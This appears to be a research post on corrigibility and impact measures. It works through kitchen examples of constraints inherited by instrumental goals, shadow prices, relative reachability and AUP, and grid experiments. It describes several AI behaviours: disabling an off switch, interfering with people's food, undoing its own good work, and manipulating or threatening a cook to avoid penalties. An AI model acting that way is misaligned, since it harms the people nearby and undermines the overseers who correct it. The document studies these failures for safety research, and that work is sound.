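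The chef in the restaurant has colleagues who share her goal, so she has a reason to act this way. A baker who knows she is alone and will need no more eggs has no such reason to put them away. Doing so would take a few seconds and gain her nothing, so if she simply maximises her objective, she won't bother. A designer who wants her to do it anyway has to build in the habit separately.

### Does the shared goal do all the work?

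Harms's main objection is that the restaurant example depends on all the chefs wanting the same thing. The constraints about being predictable and visible apply only to colleagues who share the goal. He argued that two agents that know they are working towards the same ends will naturally want to coordinate, so we don't need the notion of an instrumental goal to explain their courtesy.

Team theory supports him on this point. The waiter had reason to tell the cook about nut allergies whether or not we called his task instrumental. But the baker has no colleagues and still takes care of her eggs on the way to the shop, so a shared goal can't be the whole explanation. It helps to separate whether anything remains to be done for the goal from whether anyone else is working towards it.

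| | Is there more to do? | Do others share the goal? | What she has reason to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker fetching cocoa | Yes | She is alone | Whatever her cake still needs |
| Baker whose cake is done | No | She is alone | Nothing |
| Chef working for the restaurant | Yes | Yes | Whatever colleagues and future dishes may need |
| Chef working for her own bonus | Yes | No | Whatever her bonus still depends on |

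The unfinished work gives her a reason to spare anything at all, and the shared goal extends that reason to what her colleagues need, since their dishes are part of the same work. Neither is enough alone. The chef who works for her bonus cooks only as a means to an end, but she may still hide the best knives. Two bakers who want a single cake and nothing else share a goal, but neither will mind if the oven melts once they have it.

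The contrast in the essay's title therefore needs some adjustment. The chef is more considerate than the baker because her terminal goal is broad, long-lasting and shared with the people around her. In her case, calling the cake instrumental means that it serves such a goal. An instrumental goal that serves a narrow or private end also comes with constraints, but they protect very little that other people care about.

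Harms found it unsurprising that an agent would want its own limbs to serve it. He thought the more important questions were whether people can build an AI system that acts like one of their limbs, and whether it would stay that way as it became vastly more powerful than the people supervising it. The restaurant example can't help answer these questions, because it begins with a chef who already cares about the restaurant.

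### Closing for renovation

Even among agents that share a goal, the constraints can fail. One commenter suggested that the baker is careful only because a large goal tends to produce many subgoals, none important enough to override the rest. If so, she should stop being careful when one subgoal matters far more than the others. A chef who cares about the restaurant will indeed ruin tomorrow's flour to put out a kitchen fire.

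Another commenter gave a less dramatic example. A head chef might close a restaurant for renovation, to add seats or replace equipment. She does this for the good of the restaurant, but none of the other chefs can cook or earn a living until it reopens.

Suppose the restaurant earns 10 a week. A renovation would close it for eight weeks and raise its earnings to 13 a week afterwards.

| | Total after 26 weeks | Total after 52 weeks |
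|---|---|---|
| Stay open | 260 | 520 |
| Renovate | 234 | 572 |

A head chef who looks half a year ahead should keep the restaurant open, while one who looks a full year ahead should close it, even though both have the same colleagues and the same respect for them. The commenter concluded that progress towards a terminal goal needn't be steady, so an action's effect on nearby subgoals may be a poor guide to what an agent will do in the long run.

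Wentworth and Lorell can accept this without giving up their argument. A colleague's subgoal matters to the head chef only because it helps the restaurant, so it stops mattering when something else helps more. If she had followed a fixed rule against making her colleagues' work much harder, she could never have renovated, which is the kind of paralysis Harms had in mind.

But this limits how much an implicit constraint can prevent. The head chef has no reason to disrupt her colleagues carelessly, but she has good reason to disrupt them when she calculates that the restaurant will gain. If she overestimates the benefit of new seats, the constraint won't stop her. The chefs' need to earn a living isn't part of the restaurant's success, so it matters to her only if losing them would hurt the business.

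### Advice, manipulation and lost purposes

In May 2026, Steven Byrnes raised a different objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes is looking for a way to stop advanced AI systems from manipulating people, and he placed Wentworth and Lorell's proposal among attempts to minimise an agent's impact. He argued that a limit on impact can't separate manipulation from good advice or plain facts. Changing what somebody wants usually has large consequences, so limiting impact might prevent manipulation, but good advice also changes what people want, and plain facts can too.

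This matters less in the kitchen. If the chef tells the waiter that the fish has run out, he changes his recommendations, and both are glad, because they agree on what the restaurant needs. Their common goal gives us a standard for judging whether she influenced him well, though she might still be tempted to lie to a waiter who makes poor use of the truth. Byrnes is worried about people who are still working out what they want. They may have no settled goal to serve as the standard, so his objection is much stronger against using the idea to govern how an AI system treats its users.

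Wentworth replied in the discussion of Byrnes's post that a capable general-purpose mind must have some way of keeping its parts from manipulating one another. He argued that such a mind solves a problem by splitting it into subproblems and passing them to further copies of the same problem-solving process. One copy could often do its own job better by taking over another, but if this happened all the time, the mind would never solve anything complicated. Wentworth admitted that he couldn't say how a mind prevents this.

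Byrnes illustrated the argument with a wet wool sweater. Somebody wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry the sweater. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but would also shrink it. He suggested that people avoid this mistake by keeping the larger aim in mind as they work on the smaller one. Wentworth answered that people often get caught up in a subgoal, forget why they wanted it, and pursue it in ways that don't help the original goal.

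That observation complicates the claim that the constraints need no special mechanism. The larger goal does imply them, and an agent that worked out all the consequences of its actions would respect them, but an agent with limited attention may not, even if it has the right goal. How reliably an AI system takes the larger goal into account would then depend on how people built and trained it.

Wentworth and Lorell have mostly worked on a related problem. Their 2025 update to *The Plan*, which describes their research programme, reports that they spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, a mathematical account of when different minds will use the same concepts to describe the same data. Lorell's posts since the essay mostly continue in that direction. This work may help explain why different people would divide a plan into the same subproblems, but it doesn't provide a formula for each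 subproblem's constraints.

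## Can the constraints on an instrumental goal be calculated?

The constraints can be calculated for some kinds of plan. The first research task on Wentworth and Lorell's list is to take a class of optimisation problems, divide each problem into subproblems, and write out the constraints that each subproblem inherits from the rest. Much of the mathematics already exists, because firms and engineers have the same difficulty when they split up a large problem.

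Suppose a kitchen has 12 eggs and two chefs. The baker can make recipe A, recipe B, or nothing, and each egg she leaves adds 1 to the value of the other chef's dishes.

| Baker's choice | Eggs used | Value of the cake | Value of the leftover eggs | Total for the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Recipe A | 4 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Recipe B | 8 | 11 | 4 | 15 |

A baker who cares only about her cake picks B, but the kitchen does better with A. To write this down generally, let x be the baker's plan, f(x) the value of her cake and h(x) the number of eggs she uses. Let G(s) be the most the other chef can make of s eggs. The baker's instrumental goal is then to choose x to maximise

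f(x) + G(12 − h(x))

If the cake were her terminal goal, the expression would contain only f(x). G covers everything the rest of the plan needs from her, and she is least likely to know this part because it depends on the other chef's menu, his skill and what his customers order. The practical question is whether something simpler, such as a limit on eggs or a price, can replace G.

### A price for eggs

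If the restaurant charges the baker 1 per egg, recipe A leaves her with 6, recipe B with 3, and baking nothing with 0. Each figure is 12 below the kitchen's total for that option, so she now ranks the options in the same order as those totals, without having seen the other chef's menu.

The price doesn't have to be exact. At a price of p per egg, A beats B when 10 − 4p is more than 11 − 8p, which means p is above 0.25. A beats baking nothing when p is below 2.5. The restaurant could set the price at a third of the true value, or at double, and still get the right cake.

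Mathematicians call a price of this kind a Lagrange multiplier and write it λ. Suppose the other chef chooses a plan y, which is worth g(y) and uses k(y) eggs. Instead of forbidding the two of them to use more than 12, we can charge them for it, and maximise

f(x) + g(y) − λ[h(x) + k(y) − 12]

which is the same as

[f(x) − λh(x)] + [g(y) − λk(y)] + 12λ

Each bracket contains only one chef's plan, so the baker and the other chef can work separately. If their plans together use exactly 12 eggs, no other pair of plans that uses 12 eggs or fewer is worth more. Such a pair would cost no more at the same egg price, so if it were worth more, at least one chef would have preferred their part of it. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* notes that the method works on any set of options and doesn't need smooth curves. It may fail to find a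 solution, but any solution it finds is correct.

λ is also called the shadow price, because it normally equals what one more unit would be worth to the whole plan. A thirteenth egg would be worth 1. If the plan has more of something than it can use, its shadow price is zero, so the baker can waste eggs that nobody will need.

### How to find the price

Someone still has to work out λ. Suppose the chefs also share 12 litres of milk, and each finds extra milk less useful the more they have. When the baker has m litres, a little more is worth 10 − m per litre to her. For the other chef, it is worth 8 − m. At a price of 1, they ask for 9 and 7 litres, which is 4 litres too many. If a coordinator keeps raising the price by a quarter of the excess, the price goes to 2, 2.5, 2.75 and so on towards 3, where the chefs take 7 and 5 litres and use exactly the 12 litres available.

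Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) call this dual decomposition in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*. In primal decomposition, the coordinator sets amounts instead of prices. It might give each chef 6 litres, ask what a little more would be worth (4 to the baker, 2 to the other chef), and move milk to the baker until the answers match. Both methods end with 7 litres for the baker and 5 for the other chef. But the amounts add up to the milk in the fridge at every step, while chefs who act on a price that is still too low will run out. That is a reason to use amounts if the agents have to start work before the calculation is finished.

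The best-known method of this type is older, and comes from Dantzig and Wolfe's *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (1960). It applies to problems in which values and requirements are all proportional to quantities. A coordinator sends out prices, and the manager of each part sends back the best plan at those prices. The coordinator finds the best mix of the proposals received so far that fits the total supply, calculates new prices from that mix, and repeats. The process always finishes. Dantzig and Wolfe thought it gave some justification for decentralised decisions inside firms.

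But in their method, the coordinator chooses the final mix. At the right prices, a manager may find several plans equally good, and only some combinations of them fit together. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that in many cases no prices will lead a company's divisions, deciding independently, to do what is best for the whole company. So even in the favourable case, the baker may need both a price and an instruction about which of two equally profitable cakes to bake.

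### Virtual property rights

One commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay imagined being an AI that controls many robots but can't plan all their movements together. The commenter would set up an internal market with prices for iron ore, robot-hours and everything else, go through the decisions one by one looking for ways to "make money", and update the prices. Corrigibility would then mean something like respecting a system of virtual property rights, including unusual ones such as allowances to emit noise or heat. Wentworth accepted this translation and said he hoped, in these terms, that many different goals would lead to similar ways of dividing up the rights.

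The commenter stressed that a single mind would do the whole calculation, so nobody would bargain or hide information. Separate agents might, depending on what they want. A chef who wants the restaurant to do well will report truthfully what extra milk would be worth to her, while one who wants a bigger bonus for herself has reason to exaggerate.

The commenter also claimed that real firms rarely use internal prices and profit greatly when they do. The commenter's example was charging 0.1% of a warehouse's upkeep to a couch that fills 4 of its 4,000 square metres. This charge isn't quite a shadow price, which would be zero in a half-empty warehouse because the couch would displace nothing.

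Another commenter supported this with a theorem that every efficient division of resources has some set of prices that supports it, provided that agents always weakly prefer more of a good to less and nobody's demand depends on what others have. Those two conditions aren't enough, because the standard theorem also needs convexity, which roughly means that in-between plans are at least as good as extremes. Convexity fails when eggs and cakes come only in whole units.

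### When no price works

Suppose the baker has 6 eggs and nobody else wants them. A small cake uses 4 eggs and is worth 5, while a large cake uses 8 and is worth 12. She only has enough eggs for the small cake, so making it is her best plan. If she were guided only by a price per egg, she would choose the large cake at any price below 1.5 and no cake at any price above it. At exactly 1.5, the large cake and no cake are tied, and the small cake would lose her 1. So no price would lead her to make the small cake, but a rule to use at most 6 eggs would.

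If we plot each option by its eggs and its value, the small cake lies below the straight line from "nothing" to the large cake. A price can only select options on the outer edge. Similarly, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* proves that in problems made up of yes-or-no choices, multipliers can produce the best solution only if it is a corner of the set of options.

At any price, the chefs' takings after charges plus the value of the whole stock are never less than the best attainable total. For the 6 eggs, the lowest such sum is 9, at a price of 1.5, but the best the baker can do is 5. The difference of 4, called the duality gap, measures how far a price fails for the eggs. The gap is zero for the milk, which is why a price worked perfectly there.

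A large enough market can close the gap. If a thousand such bakers pool their 6,000 eggs, then at a price of 1.5, 750 of them can bake large cakes while 250 bake nothing. This uses every egg and gives an average value of 9 per baker, though the price doesn't determine which 750 bake. Azevedo, Weyl and White (2013), in *Walrasian equilibrium in large, quasilinear markets*, prove that with a continuum of agents, each too small to affect the market alone, market-clearing prices exist whatever combinations of indivisible goods the agents prefer. Virtual prices should therefore work much better for an AI that divides a huge budget among a great many small tasks than for three agents that share an oven.

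With a few agents, there may be no prices that match what the agents want to buy with what is available, because of how goods combine. Suppose the baker needs both the oven and the mixer to make a dish worth 1, and the other chef could make a dish worth 1 with either. For the baker to buy both, they can cost at most 1 together, so one of them costs at most 0.5, and the other chef wants it too. If the other chef buys one instead, the second tool is idle and must be free. He will then switch to it unless his own is also free, in which case the baker wants both.

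*The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods* (Jagadeesan and Teytelboym, 2025) gives a version of this example with an apple and a banana. The two tools are complements for the baker, who needs both, and substitutes for the other chef. The paper shows that when each agent wants at most one of each good, this kind of inconsistency is the only general obstacle to market-clearing prices, provided we look for it among bundles of goods as well as single goods.

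Bundles matter because prices can fail even when all the goods are complements. Suppose three chefs each have a dish worth 1. One needs the oven and mixer, another the mixer and freezer, and the last the freezer and oven, so only one of them can cook. If the first chef cooks, nobody uses the freezer, so its price is zero. The oven and mixer must then cost at least 1 each to deter the other two chefs, which means the first chef pays at least 2 for a dish worth 1.

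Prices can also fail when one agent's demand depends on another's. The commenter who offered the theorem gave the example of a rich shopper who wants a designer handbag only while it is exclusive, and a poorer shopper who wants it only while the rich one carries it. Once the poorer shopper buys the bag, the rich one stops wanting it, and then the poorer one does too, so the price never settles. Two social media platforms that become more valuable as more people use them have two stable outcomes. Making either platform expensive moves everyone to the other, and the prices alone don't show which would be better.

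### Effects nobody has priced

So far the restaurant has charged only for things it knew were scarce. Suppose the baker finds a recipe C, worth 9, that uses no eggs. It occupies the oven all evening, so the other chef loses 10. Recipes A and B need the oven only briefly.

| | Value of the cake | Baker's takings at 1 per egg | Total for the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| Recipe B | 11 | 3 | 15 |
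| Recipe C | 9 | 9 | 11 |

With no charges, she bakes B and the kitchen gets 15. If she is charged only for eggs, she bakes C and the kitchen gets 11. A partial list of prices can be worse than none, because it pushes the agent towards whatever the list leaves out. Penalties for broken vases have the same problem, but here the agent needn't be looking for a loophole, because C looks like the cheapest cake.

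The commenter who proposed the internal market answered that the AI would notice an unpriced effect and promptly price it. Harms thought this mostly right but doubted that it was always practical. He gave the example of damage to an AI's reputation in a civilisation that responds to its actions in complex and chaotic ways. Calculating a price for that damage may be harder than avoiding it by a wide margin and judging each exception separately.

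Even complete prices would leave out the taxi driver whose street the deliveries block, unless the blockage eventually costs the restaurant something.

### Limits, prices and checking the final goal

Harms's forward-checking, in which an agent tests each action against the final goal, amounts to using G itself. The baker calculates that G is 18 for recipe A and 15 for recipe B, so she picks A. This method always picks the right action, but she can use it only if she has a final goal and knows what it is.

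Calculating the constraints can also take a lot of computation, as with the ten builders and their ten billion joint plans. If the builders interact only through priced resources, each can check its own ten actions separately, for a total of a hundred checks for each set of prices the coordinator tries.

A limit takes even less effort, but it doesn't adapt when the value of a leftover egg changes. The table below shows this for the original two recipes if the baker may use at most 7 eggs.

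| Value of a leftover egg | Best plan for the kitchen | Total under the best plan | Total with a limit of 7 eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recipe B | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | Recipe A | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | Bake nothing | 36 | 34 |

She bakes A every time. When the other chef has gone home, the limit restricts her unnecessarily, and when he has an urgent order, she can still take eggs he badly needs. A price fixed at 1 would cause the same mistakes, but a price that changed with the value of an egg would avoid them. The losses here are small, which is somewhat reassuring if the limit can only be set roughly.

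Harms fears much larger losses, from constraints that cripple an agent, and the kitchen example shows how they could arise. If the baker must never leave the other chef worse off, she can't take any eggs, and the kitchen gets 12 instead of 18. If the rule is loosened to 7 eggs, it permits recipe C. Wentworth and Lorell's constraint was against making other subgoals *much* harder, so a designer who wants to avoid both failures has to define "much" with a number.

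### Someone to ask

Harms preferred an agent that stops and asks when it may be leaving normal bounds. Such an agent needs a principal to ask. An agent that merely satisfies instrumental constraints has no principal, and Harms considered this a major difference from corrigibility.

Asking helps when the agent lacks information. Suppose leftover eggs are equally likely to be worth 0 or 3, and the baker can't tell which. Without asking, her best choice is recipe A, which gives the kitchen 22 on average. If she asks first, she bakes B in one case and nothing in the other, for an average of 23.5. She should ask whenever the interruption would lose the kitchen less than 1.5.

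But this calculation doesn't provide everything Harms wants from a principal. Once the baker feels sure what the eggs are worth, she sees nothing to gain from asking and stops, even if she is wrong about their value. A corrigible agent would let its principal overrule it even then.

A comment beneath *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* describes a stricter arrangement. Before acting, the AI lists the effects it predicts, including side effects such as boiling the oceans, and its operators veto those they dislike. The AI may then cause only the kinds of effect they have approved, and must stop and ask again if it discovers a new kind partway through. This replaces the list of penalties with human judgement, but the AI also needs an approved way to ask for approval. The commenter saw no solution to that regress beyond building in a few approved channels from the start.

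Harms did see some use for the constraints themselves. He was most interested in whether thinking about them could suggest rules of thumb or training examples for corrigible agents.

### Why plans need to come apart

Every method so far assumes that the baker and the other chef affect each other through only a few shared things, such as eggs, milk and the oven. Boyd and colleagues call these complicating variables and say that primal decomposition works well when there are few of them. In one of their examples, two subproblems have 20 private variables each and share only one. If every movement the baker made changed the value of every dish the other chef was making, a complete list of prices would be about as complicated as the joint plan it was meant to replace.

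The world therefore has to be modular, meaning that most things have little effect on most other things. One commenter noted that agents must also be able to break this modularity, or they would have no need to take care. The baker can fetch cocoa without thinking about eggs because the eggs are in the fridge. If she takes them with her to the shop, every bump in the road can affect the cake. The commenter suggested that agents should look after the facts that determine what affects what, such as where objects are and what condition they are in.

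People seem to divide their plans into modular parts without much effort. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* observes that the vast majority of subproblems one could specify mathematically almost never come up in anyone's plans.

An account of which subproblems do come up might also provide a measure of impact that nobody had to design. If an agent uses up an amount uᵢ of each shared resource *i*, its total charge is

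λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + …

which is a number for how much it disturbs the rest of the plan. If roughly the same resources and prices turned up in plans for many different goals, this number would mean much the same whatever the goal was.

One commenter had already looked for a "natural impact measure" of this kind, based on the idea that a plan can change one part of the world without affecting the rest. The commenter repeatedly split their own goals into smaller instrumental ones and checked whether these looked like natural abstractions, concepts that many different minds would arrive at. They didn't, which made the commenter more pessimistic. While writing this up, however, the commenter decided that the examples were weak evidence and that the idea might be more likely to work than it had seemed. A handful of examples from one person can't settle the question. For now, designers who want to penalise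 an agent's impact have to choose what to count and how heavily to weigh it.

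## How do impact measures treat other agents?

An impact measure quantifies how much an agent changes its surroundings, and the designer subtracts that amount from the agent's reward. The best-known measures date from 2018 to 2020 and are based on what the agent could still achieve after acting. An agent that breaks a vase is penalized because it can no longer put flowers in the vase. These measures include only the agent's own abilities. They treat people as part of the surroundings, so an agent with a reason to prevent change may also have a reason to stop people from changing things.

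Measures of this kind compare the actual state of the world, s, with a baseline, s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. In the simplest form, the agent receives

R(s) − β d(s; s′)

where d measures how far apart the two states are and β is the weight of the penalty. Since this is a penalty and not a ban, the task can outweigh it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. The omelette is worth the broken eggs, but saving a few steps isn't worth a broken vase.

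### What could the agent still do?

One simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Suppose a room has two vases. Once the agent has broken one, it can never get back to the baseline, so its penalty is already at the maximum and breaking the other vase doesn't increase it.

Relative reachability fixes this by considering every state the agent might want to reach. Let reach(x, y) be γⁿ if the agent can get from x to y in n steps, and 0 if it can't. (Where chance plays a part, this is the average under the best policy.) Then

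d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states and the max means that only losses count. If all that matters is which of the two vases are whole, the room has four possible states. With γ set to 1, breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach and costs 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach and costs 0.75.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, uses goals in place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, …, Rₙ, which stand for goals that nobody has asked it to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most it could collect under Rᵢ after taking action *a*, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

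R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The absolute value bars make the penalty count gains as well as losses. Without the sum in the denominator, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times as large, even though the goals would be the same.

Suppose a kitchen robot must bake a cake and has two auxiliary goals, making bread and making omelettes. A rich cake uses most of the eggs, while a plain one uses some extra flour. The table leaves out the division and sets λ to 0.5.

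| | Reward | Attainable value for bread | Attainable value for omelettes | Total change | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Rich cake | 5 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Plain cake | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

The robot bakes the plain cake. With λ below a third it would bake the rich one, and with λ above 4 it would bake nothing. If we put the division back, the changes shrink by a factor of 14 and the robot bakes the rich cake instead, so a value of λ means little until we know the scale.

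Turner and colleagues reasoned that an action that ruins the designer's true goal will usually disturb many other goals too, so an agent that avoids such actions gives its designers time to correct a bad reward. They didn't assume that the true goal was among the auxiliary ones.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the penalty into a bonus. The agent earns extra reward for remaining able to do whatever task comes next:

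r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is *i*, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to finish it from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. This frames the side effect problem in terms of what the agent might have to do later.

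### Taking food from someone about to eat it

The bonus can give the robot a reason to interfere with people. Suppose a person is about to eat a sandwich, and one possible future task is to put that sandwich on a shelf. If the robot takes the sandwich now, the task will be two steps from completion and worth 0.81 when γ is 0.9. If the robot lets the person eat, the task becomes impossible and is worth 0. The robot therefore does better by taking the sandwich, although nobody has asked for it and the robot has no use for it.

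Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and a two-state example in the 2020 paper shows how easily it arises. In the sandwich case, the two states are uneaten and eaten, and eating is irreversible. The robot gains by keeping the sandwich uneaten unless future tasks that need it eaten are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks that need it whole. If γ is 0.99, that is a hundred times as likely.

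Their remedy is to imagine a second robot that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both robots set out on the future task, and the real one earns its bonus only when both have finished:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

The idle robot lets the person eat the sandwich and so can never put it on the shelf. The real robot therefore gets no reward for that task, even if it takes the sandwich, so it has no reason to interfere.

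Formally, an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the reward for its current task removed, some policy would earn more of the bonus than the default policy does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their remedy removes every such incentive when chance plays no part. The formula then reduces to the smaller of the two robots' values, which can't be larger than the idle robot's value. It also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

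### Which baseline?

The idle robot is one of three baselines in common use, and each can go wrong.

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before it began | Stop other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if it had never acted | Undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if it had skipped only its latest action | Leave damage that it has already set in motion |

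An impact measure with a starting-state baseline can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. An inaction baseline avoids this because the hands would have moved even if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the robot can keep incurring a penalty for that difference as long as the vase stays whole. It may therefore collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. Stepwise inaction prevents this by penalizing each action only once, when the robot takes it.

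Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase lands, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase. The usual fix is to compare predictions of how the world would develop with and without the action, but this can fail too. Suppose a robot has to open a door on its way to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the robot's penalty.

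For this reason Krakovna and colleagues recommended inaction from the start in 2020, while Turner and colleagues had preferred the stepwise version. The disagreement is hard to settle in general because closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the robot. We want only the first because we want both vases whole, and the baseline contains no information about that preference.

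Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring impact. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so an agent that measures its impact against that outcome can spill coffee all over the car without penalty.

### Who answers for what other people do?

In the examples so far, people have behaved the same way whatever the agent did. But people often react to an agent, and the designer then has to decide whether to count their reactions as part of the agent's impact. By 2018, researchers had noticed that either choice causes problems.

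Suppose a kitchen robot moves some cream out of the fridge to reach the butter. A cook sees the cream and makes a sauce with it. If the robot had done nothing, the cream would still be in the fridge.

If the designer holds the robot responsible for everything its inaction would have prevented, the robot is penalized for the sauce. It can avoid the penalty by hiding the cream or keeping the cook out of the kitchen. An agent like this is clingy, meaning that it stops other people, as well as itself, from having certain effects. Better foresight makes the problem worse, because nearly anything the robot does will eventually change what somebody else does.

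If the designer doesn't penalize the robot for whatever the cook decides to do, the robot has no reason to hide the cream. But this is safe only if nobody can manipulate the cook. A robot that wants the cream gone can talk him into making a sauce, or threaten him until he does, without being penalized.

The natural compromise is to penalize manipulation but not ordinary influence. This requires someone to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and designers turned to impact measures to avoid such judgements. Byrnes's objection that a limit on impact can't distinguish manipulation from good advice reflects the same difficulty.

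AUP penalizes changes in the agent's abilities rather than events in the kitchen. If the cook would have used the cream anyway, the loss is already in the baseline and the robot is not penalized. If he uses it because the robot moved it, and the robot can predict this, the robot is penalized for its reduced ability to cook with cream. AUP therefore tends to hold the robot responsible for the cook's response, and it still gives the robot some reason to keep the cream out of sight. It can also be too lenient, since a penalty on changes in one agent's abilities may miss changes in what other agents can do.

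### The early experiments

The first tests took place on small grids where people follow fixed routines, so the experiments could detect interference but not manipulation.

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 grids, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Agents with either a relative reachability or an AUP-style penalty removed the sushi when the baseline was the starting state, but left it alone with either inaction baseline. An agent with no penalty also left it alone most of the time, which suggests that the starting-state penalties caused the kind of harm they were meant to prevent.

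Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grids. The agent earned 1 point for its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 points if it caused the side effect being tested. The agent had 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. The full version of AUP used stepwise inaction, counted both gains and losses, and looked nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

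| | Don't wedge a crate in a corner | Don't bump into a person | Don't disable the off switch | Don't put a rescued vase back | Don't block a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
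| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The off switch shows why AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. If the agent does nothing, somebody shuts it down, and its ability to achieve any auxiliary goal falls to zero. Disabling the switch preserves that ability, which is a large gain over the baseline of doing nothing. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize this, but AUP penalizes it heavily, so the agent leaves the switch alone even though no auxiliary reward involves it.

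Surprisingly, random goals worked. As few as five were enough in a version that learned without a model of the grid, although that version failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues took the success of random goals as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

The penalty weight λ still had to be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could achieve nothing else afterward. The penalty for finishing was therefore its entire attainable value, which became exactly λ after the division. Finishing was worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the default setting, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

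*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Coloured cells live, die and spread by simple rules on a large grid, which can have billions of states instead of dozens. The agent earned reward for growing grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns in between. The side effect score compared the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

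This time there was one auxiliary reward. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of that reward it could attain before training on its task with the penalty. The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

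| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grow grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Grow grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Grow grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but they vary a lot, and the main comparison used the same levels for training and scoring. In further tests of the first task, side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but agents trained with AUP caused fewer than the agent without a penalty, whichever AUP setting they used.

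Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also tried a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP in levels where the agent had to remove cells and in levels with more green cells, because little there moved unless the agent moved it. When new cells kept appearing, an agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues ran their future-task agents on the sushi grid in 2020. Without a baseline, the agent interfered with the sushi once per episode, and with one it never did. When a small neural network estimated the values instead of an exact calculation, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The baseline made no difference to ordinary side effects, which the network version reduced from 1 per episode to 0.12 on a grid with a vase. On the largest puzzle,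 where the agent collected three coins among three boxes, side effects fell from 3 to 1.04. A reward for being able to return to the starting state didn't help there, because picking up a coin already made returning impossible and the agent lost no further reward by jamming the boxes against the walls.

### Penalties for language-model agents

It is hard to calculate what a language-model agent could still achieve under each of several auxiliary goals, so recent work has kept only parts of these measures.

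The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* stays closest to AUP. Several overseers, usually smaller models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is

Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is a cautious default action. Nobody has to guess the weight, because it changes after every step:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm the last action did, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.15 and η at 0.1, a violation with ℓ = 1 raises the weight by 0.085, and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.015. The weight holds steady when 15% of steps are violations, which is the rate the designer chose.

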